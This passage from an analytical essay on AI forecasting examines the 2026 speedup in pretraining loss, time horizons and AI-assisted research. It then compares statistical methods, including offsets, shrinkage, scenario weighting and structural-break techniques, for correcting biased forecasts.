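Reading these signs still takes judgement. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expected no site much larger than the current leader, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. A modeller who read that gap as the start of a lasting slowdown would lower the 2028 forecast just as the larger sites were due to open.

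## What the acceleration of 2026 does to each method

The slowdown hasn't arrived yet, and AI progress sped up in 2026, about sevenfold on one measure and hardly at all on others. An offset based on slower years will now leave forecasts too low. A forecaster whose model depends only on computation has to explain why progress sped up when growth in computation apparently didn't.

### How much progress sped up

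The sevenfold figure is for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Developers rarely publish this measure, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's measurements, partly to encourage shared safety limits. The measurements cover 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code.

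According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of 47%.

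*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times.

The 0.022 is an average over a very uneven period. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop that would take three and a half years at the average rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3.

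Some of this pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for this. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that this made little difference for models anyone can download. Their losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

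Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

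METR's time horizons changed much less. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the earlier version of the chart, so growth is about 11% faster. The new tasks, which are longer and more open-ended, could easily account for this increase. Costa found that an earlier revision of METR's tasks had raised measured growth by about 20% without any change in the AI systems.

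The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for completion times that were guessed, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

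The largest change in a general measure of ability comes from Anthropic, where METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

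| Measure | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | about 7 times (4 to 10) |
| Anthropic's internal capability index | about 2 times (1.1 to 2.9) |
| METR's time horizon | about 1.1 times |
| General capability indices from Epoch AI and METR | no matching break in 2026 |

### Why loss shows a break and capability indices don't

METR proposed an explanation for the mismatch on 5 December, in a research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). AI models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a reasoning model's intermediate steps. A developer can improve this skill and raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Both capability indices allow long outputs, so they include these gains, but pretraining loss does not.

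*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Epoch AI has measured frontier progress at 16.6 points a year on its index, so the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress.

In a note, METR raises the possibility that OpenAI improved its models mainly through reasoning training in 2024 and 2025, then mainly through pretraining in 2026. If so, loss would suddenly start falling, while overall ability could keep rising at much the same rate. METR's notes go through less review than its research reports.

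Ivanov's results for 19 downloadable reasoning models fit this explanation. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. About half the progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. Closed models may differ, and the data cover only 18 months.

So a sevenfold change in loss does not justify multiplying an offset for benchmark scores or time horizons by seven. To correct forecasts of a capability index, an analyst should use errors from forecasts of that index. The general indices show no sudden break to correct for.

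### Was it a catch-up?

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. Outsiders usually estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five to six months between Spud and the model gw identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for one.

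This explanation fits OpenAI's nearly flat loss over almost three years, and it helps explain how the later fall could be so steep. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, effective compute grew about tenfold a year, and under the usual scaling laws each further tenfold increase lowers loss by no more than the one before. If OpenAI's pretraining had kept up that pace until 2026, improving seven times as fast would have required at least seven tenfold increases in effective compute a year, or ten-million-fold growth. It is much more plausible that its pretraining had fallen behind that pace.

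If gw is right, loss should soon fall more slowly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a similar process for companies that agree to stop lowering loss but keep discovering better algorithms. A company that abandoned the limit could use all those discoveries at once and return close to its old trend. After that, it would have no stored-up discoveries left to use.

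A rough calculation shows what this means for the next year or two. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 about three and a half years later, an average of 0.043 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the time needed to reach 0.70 is

- (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or about 5 months, at the pace since February 2026
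- (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.043 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months, at the average pace since GPT-4.

gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and doesn't claim that it is definitely true. It is an explanation of OpenAI's loss in particular. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so a catch-up in pretraining is a less natural explanation for the speed-up there.

### Larger models or later reasoning training

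Anthropic could have moved ahead by training a larger model. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and finds that it fits quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump would raise later forecasts once, and only the steeper slope would make the gap grow. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

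Nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticised Bio Anchors for relying on Moore's law, offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

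On this view, Anthropic should keep its new pace, much as OpenAI did after the earlier speedup that Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. But there is no reason to expect another doubling next year. This view also explains how Anthropic could speed up so much while the industry changed less, since it took the lead from a company that had already sped up. An analyst who applies an offset to forecasts of the best model from any company might barely need to change that offset, while one forecasting Anthropic's models would need a much larger correction.

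### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. AI assistance has the largest consequences of the possible explanations, because better AI would speed up research further, which would produce better AI sooner.

Anthropic's researchers would have to be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute grows through both training computation and better algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of training computation, a the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, both in logarithms, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, then

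c + m × a = 2 × (c + a), so m = 2 + c/a.

If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, m is about 3.2. With Epoch AI's more recent best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency, m is about 2.6. Cotra gives a similar range of 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research labour times the square root of computation for experiments. If the computation doesn't change, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that it now takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, but people aren't very good at judging how much faster a tool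 makes them.

The required increase in labour is much smaller if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong incentive to do this, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. He uses a model in which

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45.

Tripling the rate of progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour (3^(1/0.55)) if research computation stayed on its old path. If both inputs rose by the same factor, three times as much of each would be enough. In that case, Tadepalli's estimate puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule out a faster rise in research computation, because computation for experiments could have grown faster while training runs grew at their old pace.

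Outsiders can't settle the disagreement with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

Forecasts for next year differ widely even among people who accept METR's estimate. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless on its own. A shortage of computation could still eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no serious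 bottleneck over the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this.

### How far an offset now falls short

The formula for how far an offset overshoots in a slowdown also works when growth speeds up. Suppose time horizons doubled every four months in the calibration period, or three times a year, and now double every three months, or four times a year. After two years the error is

(3 − 4) × 2 = −2 doublings,

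so the corrected forecast is four times too low. Starting from a three-hour horizon, the forecast is 192 hours and the outcome is 768.

The analyst should still keep the offset in this example. Without it, forecasters who assume a doubling every seven months would predict 32 hours, which is too low by a factor of 24. When growth speeds up, an upward offset that was right before becomes too small, but removing it makes the forecast worse.

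METR's measured doubling time of 3.6 months gives a smaller error than the three-month example, provided the calibration period was already fast:

| Doubling time in calibration period | Doubling time afterwards | Two-year forecast with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.6 months | 1.6 times too low |
| 4 months | 3 months | 4 times too low |
| 7 months | 3.6 months | 9 times too low |

The seven-month row applies to an analyst who uses the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Most of the error in that row comes from including the slow years before 2024. The analyst could have reduced it before 2026 by calibrating on a shorter period.

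When forecasts are used to warn of dangerous capabilities, an offset that is too small leaves a period without protection. If a threshold is six doublings away, an offset based on a four-month doubling time puts it 24 months away, but AI crosses it after 18 months if horizons double every three months. A company that needs 18 months to build a safeguard would start in month 6 and finish in month 24, six months too late. Without the offset, it would expect the threshold in month 42 and start in month 24, six months after AI had crossed it.

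Waiting for new errors to correct the offset is slow, because a two-year forecast made in February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, can't be checked until February 2028. The analyst could instead use six-month forecasts, some of which can already be checked. But if 2026 was mostly a catch-up, an offset reset to this year's pace would be too large next year. If the analyst shortened the doubling time from four months to three and the actual doubling time then returned to four, the next two-year forecast would be four times too high.

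The new pace may also not apply to every ability. METR's update included tasks that depend heavily on judgement, and AI systems did poorly on some of them. The systems designed new tests of AI for METR, but its staff judged none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An offset based on coding tasks could easily be too large for a threshold that depends on such judgement.

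### Repairing a model that counts only computation

Growth in chip sales slowed while growth in time horizons sped up, but chip sales are a poor guide to one laboratory's research computation. METR found that Anthropic's training computation kept growing at about its old rate while its progress roughly doubled, which is a closer test of a model that ties progress to computation alone.

That is hard to reconcile with the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which steady growth in research computation gives steady growth in time horizons. If Tadepalli is right that a much larger share of computation went to experiments, their model could still be right about total computation, but it would need a different repair, because it assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total.

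The evidence so far favours adding research labour, both human and AI, as a separate input. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for the efficiency of algorithms, A, labour (L) would join the computation spent on experiments (E):

growth rate of A = k × L^a × E^b / A^β.

Here a and b set how much each input matters, and k and β mean the same as before. The modeller also has to make L rise as AI improves, which creates the feedback between better AI and faster research. If a is zero, the equation again depends on computation alone.

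Davidson's 2023 model and the AI Futures Project's models already include this kind of feedback, so the harder part is choosing its strength. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated, which made its forecast date about two years later. METR's findings suggest that this repair may have gone in the wrong direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the measured acceleration to be several months ahead of even the original *AI 2027* scenario.

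The published estimates still allow a very wide range of feedback strengths. If Anthropic's pace is 2.9 times its old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's help adds about 1.5 times the old pace. If Anthropic's pace is actually 1.1 times its old one and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI's help adds only 0.05 times the old pace, and a model without feedback would do almost as well as one with it.

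## Ways to use both methods together

A modeller who adds research labour to a forecasting model still has to guess how strongly AI speeds up AI research. She can repair the causes of error she understands and use an offset for the rest, but this works only if she makes the repairs first.

### Why the repair comes first

Suppose the old model predicted that the best system would score 50 on last year's test, and it scored 70. An analyst traces 12 points of the 20-point error to growth in computation and adds a term for it to the model. The repaired model gives 62 for last year, so the remaining error is 62 − 70 = −8.

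This year's test is equally hard, and computation has grown as before. The repaired model gives 62 again, and correcting for its remaining 8-point error raises the forecast to 70. If she had used the old method's error instead, she would have forecast 62 + 20 = 82. That is 12 points higher because it counts the effect of computation twice, once in the model and again in the offset.

A forecaster can repair the model and then apply an offset for the error that remains. To measure that error, the forecaster has to run the repaired model on past years. Because they chose the repair knowing how those years turned out, the model will probably fit those years better than it fits the future, so this test will tend to underestimate the remaining error.

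The AI Futures Project fixed a double count in its own forecast in mid-2026. Its forecasters had compared the observed growth in time horizons with the growth in effective compute that people would have achieved without AI's help. That overstated how much each gain in effective compute lengthened time horizons. They then applied this estimate to future growth that did include AI's help, which made the forecast too fast.

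The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Eli Lifland's adjustment for unknown mistakes, which corrects for the error that remains after a model is repaired. He wanted a smaller adjustment than he had used for the *AI 2027* model because people had tested the new model more thoroughly. That is sensible, but an analyst who has a record of past errors can choose a better adjustment by using that record as well as judgement.

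### Shrinking an offset based on few errors

The 2025 survey gave an offset of 6.6 points with a standard error of 6.0. Applying all of it treats a very rough estimate as a fact, and ignoring it throws away evidence. Statisticians use a compromise called shrinkage, which multiplies the estimate by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error, and τ is the prior spread, meaning how far from zero the analyst expected the bias to be before she saw any errors. With a prior spread of 8 points,

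w = 8² / (8² + 6.0²) = 64 / 100 = 0.64,

and the offset becomes 0.64 × 6.6 ≈ 4.2 points. A forecast of 50 rises to about 54 instead of 57.

The prior spread is also a judgement. A spread of 4 would give an offset of 2.0 points and a spread of 16 would give 5.8, so the analyst should choose it before she calculates anything. The choice matters less as more forecast errors are recorded. With 16 independent benchmarks and the same scatter, the standard error would fall to about 3, and a prior spread of 8 would also give an offset of 5.8.

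The formula shrinks the offset towards zero, which assumes that no bias was the best guess to begin with. Someone who started from the 11.6 points by which Hypermind's forecasters missed in 2022 would get

0.64 × 6.6 + 0.36 × 11.6 ≈ 8.4 points,

twice as much. Zero seems the better starting point for people who have read about the earlier misses, since they have probably corrected some of their bias already.

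Some research in economics supports partial correction. *A hybrid forecasting approach for piece-wise stationary time series* (2006) describes a method for data whose average may have shifted shortly before the forecast. It treats the size and date of the shift as uncertain. In simulations, the method compared favourably with both full correction and no correction.

### Giving recent errors more weight

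If the bias changes over time, old errors become misleading. An analyst can keep a running average, b, and update it whenever a new error, e, comes in:

new b = λ × e + (1 − λ) × old b.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly she forgets. After a lasting change in the bias, n new errors bring the average a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of the way to its new value. But a high λ also lets more noise through. If individual errors have a scatter of σ and the record is long, the noise in the offset is σ × √(λ / (2 − λ)). With a scatter of 10 points, the trade looks like this:

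| λ | Errors needed to cover half the change | Noise in the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2.3 points |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.8 points |

A weather model that runs twice a day produces 14 errors in a week. Many AI forecasts come due only once a year, and those that come due together tend to miss for the same reason, so collecting 14 separate errors could take 14 years. An offset that responds within two years will therefore be very noisy unless forecasters also collect forecasts that come due sooner.

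The analyst can also avoid choosing λ by calculating the average of the latest error, the latest two, the latest three and so on back to the start, then averaging those averages. Suppose her errors, oldest first, are −20, −20, −20 and −5. The four averages are −5, −12.5, −15 and −16.25, and their mean is about −12.2, so she would add 12.2 points to her next forecast. A plain average would have her add 16.25, and the latest error alone would have her add 5. Her correction has started to shrink in case the bias has too, but she loses little accuracy if the last error was a fluke.

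### Making the offset depend on computation

Both of those techniques wait for errors to show that something has changed. An analyst who suspects that forecasters miss by more when computation grows faster can fit a line to their past errors:

error = a + c × g,

where g is the growth in computation, in doublings a year. In an invented record of four years, computation grew by 1, 2, 3 and 2 doublings, and the errors were −12, −19, −31 and −22 points. The line that fits best is

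error = −2 − 9.5 × g.

A plain offset would add 21 points however much computation grew. The conditional offset adds 21 points if computation doubles twice next year, but only 11.5 if it doubles once. The forecaster can lower her forecast as soon as she sees growth in computation slowing, without waiting for the forecast to prove wrong.

Making the offset depend on growth in computation, g, is close to repairing the model and has the same weaknesses. The forecaster needs a forecast of g and the right measure of it. Growth in the world's chip sales slowed after 2023 while time horizons grew faster, so a line fitted to chip sales might well have sloped the wrong way. If the repaired model already includes computation, the offset shouldn't include it too, except to correct a demonstrated error in the model's estimate of its effect.

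Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, suggest another way to combine the two methods. They start with a simple forecast that adapts to past breaks, such as a recent trend, and use a causal model only to estimate the effect of a known change:

combined forecast = simple forecast + (model with the change − model without it).

For example, an offset forecast gives 70. A repaired model gives 66 if computation keeps quadrupling and 56 if it only doubles, and the analyst has good evidence that it will only double. The combined forecast adds the difference between the model's two results to the offset forecast, giving 70 + (56 − 66) = 60. If the model is 4 points too low in both cases, that error cancels out. Averaging 70 and 56 would give 63, which mixes the model's 4-point error with the offset forecast's error from leaving out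 the slowdown.

The model doesn't have to be very accurate to improve the forecast. Hendry and Mizon point out that an estimated effect is useful if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. If the true effect of slower growth is −10 points, any estimate between 0 and −20 reduces the forecast's error.

Their example from Britain shows why a failed forecasting model can still be worth keeping. After a 1984 change in the law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, people's holdings of cash and bank deposits grew by more than 40% in a couple of years. Economists' equations for the demand for money failed badly, but they worked once economists subtracted the new interest from the cost of holding money. A simple rule that growth would match the previous period's had never failed.

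### Mixing slower, unchanged and faster growth

Often nobody knows whether growth will change. The analyst can then make a separate forecast for each possibility and give each one a weight. Here is an invented case for a time horizon that starts at three hours, two years ahead:

| Growth | Weight | Doublings in two years | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, doubling every 7 months | 25% | 3.4 | 32 hours |
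| Unchanged, every 4 months | 50% | 6 | 192 hours |
| Faster, every 3 months | 25% | 8 | 768 hours |

The mean is

0.25 × 3.4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 ≈ 5.9 doublings,

or about 174 hours. (Averaging the hours instead would give 296, because the fastest case dominates.) The spread has to include both the uncertainty within each case and the distance between them. If p is a case's weight, m its forecast and s its standard deviation, then

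variance = sum of p × (s² + (m − mean)²).

If each case has a standard deviation of one doubling, the combined standard deviation is 1.9 doublings. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is then about 46 to 650 hours. The middle case alone gives a forecast of 192 hours, with a range of 96 to 384. Adding the other two cases hardly changes the forecast but makes the range much wider, so an analyst who reports only the mean leaves out most of what she has learned.

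The weights are the weak point of this approach. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses a similar division, with five futures in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but the government doesn't offer them as predictions. Surveys can supply weights if respondents are asked how probable each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel what share of members would eventually pick each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that the institute then reported these shares as probabilities. Someone who is certain that the moderate scenario will win with 60% of the votes would answer 60%, even though they put its probability of winning at 100%.

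It is cleaner to collect both unconditional and conditional forecasts, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did. The median unconditional forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group surveyed, including economists and employees of AI companies. The survey also collected forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress. Readers who disagree about how likely rapid progress is can weight the conditional forecasts by their own probabilities.

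### What economists found after structural breaks

Economists have compared many of these techniques on data with structural breaks. The best-controlled comparison is by Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*. They simulated series in which the average shifted once, shortly after forecasting began, and compared each method with an ordinary model fitted to all the data. These are the changes in typical error:

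| Method | No break | Small break | Largest break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all window lengths | +1% | −2% | −27% |
| Recent data weighted slightly more (λ = 0.05) | +4% | −2% | −37% |
| Recent data weighted heavily (λ from 0.1 to 0.3) | +25% | +16% | −42% |
| Latest 20 observations only | +9% | +2% | −42% |
| Monitoring | 0% | 0% | −18% |

Monitoring means testing for a break every period and, after detecting one, gradually switching to a model fitted only to data from after the break. By the time a test detects a break, however, the forecaster has already made several bad forecasts and still has little new data.

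The economists then tried the methods on 94 British and 97 American economic series. For Britain, averaging over windows cut errors by 8% to 10% on average, while monitoring cut them by only 2% to 3%. For the United States, where they found far fewer breaks, averaging raised errors by 3% in one period and cut them by 5% in another. Giving recent data heavy weight raised the average error in all five periods they tested, although it worked extremely well on a few series.

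Altansukh and Osborn (2021) got similar results for American productivity in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*. Averaging over windows raised the mean squared error by 2% where they found no break in the model's coefficients and cut it by 17% and 24% where they found one. One standard procedure sometimes detected a break in the series without one, and discarding the data from before that supposed break raised the squared error by 17%.

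No method was best in every case. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) also found this in 60 economic series. Modelling the break was important for many of them, but simpler methods did well on many others.

*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2020) concludes that small breaks are usually best ignored. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a summary of their work, puts the size at which a break is worth modeling at between one and three standard deviations, depending on when the break happened. METR's doubling time for time horizons fell from about 4 months to 3.6 this year, which adds a third of a doubling over 12 months. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three and a half doublings wide, which implies a standard deviation of nearly one doubling. On that rough comparison, the change in time horizons is too small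 to justify discarding the earlier errors. This conclusion does not extend to the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

An analyst who can't decide between a repaired model and an offset can also average their forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, notes that adding a competing forecast works like an intercept correction, which is one reason combining helps after a break. With only a handful of AI forecasts to learn from, equal weights are a reasonable default, even if one method has done better so far. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that equal weights often beat estimated ones, because estimating the weights adds error.

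Most of these economic studies forecast one quarter ahead and had a hundred or more observations. AI forecasters have far fewer observations and usually forecast further ahead, so they have even more reason to avoid methods that react strongly to the latest error.

### Acting on an earlier date than the forecast

Suppose a dangerous threshold is six doublings away. With the same three cases and weights, AI crosses it after 18 months with a probability of 25%, after 24 months with a probability of 50%, and after 42 months with a probability of 25%. The mean is 27 months. A company has to decide when its safeguard should be ready, and it judges that each month without protection costs nine times as much as each month of being ready too soon:

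| Safeguard ready in month | Average months late | Average months early | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 27 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 37.5 |

Month 18 is the cheapest of these by a wide margin. In general, the company should choose the date by which the chance that AI has already crossed the threshold is

cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late),

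which here is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the safeguard takes 18 months to build, the company should start now, even though its best estimate of the crossing is more than two years away.

None of this is a reason to publish a forecast of 18 months. If a forecaster did so, and such thresholds took 27 months on average, the forecasts would be nine months too early on average (18 − 27 = −9). An analyst calculating an offset would then move the next forecast nine months later, removing the caution without anyone having decided to. An official might instead add another margin to a date that already contained one. A second planner with different concerns, perhaps a regulator worried about burdening small companies, couldn't recover the original estimate.

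A planner may also need the causal model for questions that the most accurate forecast can't answer. Hendry and Mizon stress that the most accurate forecasting method is not necessarily a good basis for policy. A trend line with an offset might forecast time horizons very well, but its forecast is the same whether or not governments limit computation. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments did slow it down and AI crossed a capability threshold later than forecast, the delay wouldn't show that the forecasts had been biased, and an analyst shouldn't include it in an offset.

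### A test that others could run

Nobody has compared these corrections on a common set of AI forecasts, but the archives are now large enough to start. Whoever runs the comparison would collect past forecasts, along with the date each was made, the date it came due, its range and the exact rules for deciding the outcome. They should analyse different groups of forecasters separately. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that when its experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress, so a single offset would probably be wrong for both groups.

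Before any scoring, every entrant would publish its full correction, including the unit of error, the prior spread, λ and any scenario weights. At a minimum, the entries should include an offset, a repaired model, the repaired model with an offset for its remaining error, and an equally weighted average of the first two. The raw forecasts and a plain trend line would serve as benchmarks.

Altansukh and Osborn used an expanding window, adding each new result to the data before making the next forecast, as Epoch AI did when it tested its curves. For these corrections, the organisers could use forecasts that came due by the end of 2023 to correct those due in the next six months, then move forward half a year at a time.

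The organisers would have to limit each forecast to information available when it was made. A two-year forecast made in January 2024 can't contribute to an offset before January 2026, when its error can be measured. Repaired models should use the estimates of computation and algorithmic progress available at the time, since later revisions would give them an unfair advantage. If a benchmark has changed its scale, the organisers need to convert the old scores or leave them out.

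The main score would be the average squared error, measured in doublings for time horizons and in log-odds for percentage scores. The organisers would divide this by the raw forecasts' error and, separately, by the trend line's error. They should also check that 80% ranges contain about 80% of the outcomes, because a method can improve the central forecast while making the range far too narrow.

Luck would be a serious problem. The outcomes of forecasts that come due together often share a cause, so the organisers should average their results and count each due date once. That leaves only ten half-yearly results between mid-2022 and the end of 2026, which is enough to identify a very bad method but probably too few to tell which of two good ones is better. The entrants would also know how those years turned out. For a fairer comparison, they could publish corrected forecasts for 2027 before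 the year begins and not change their formulas until the results are in.
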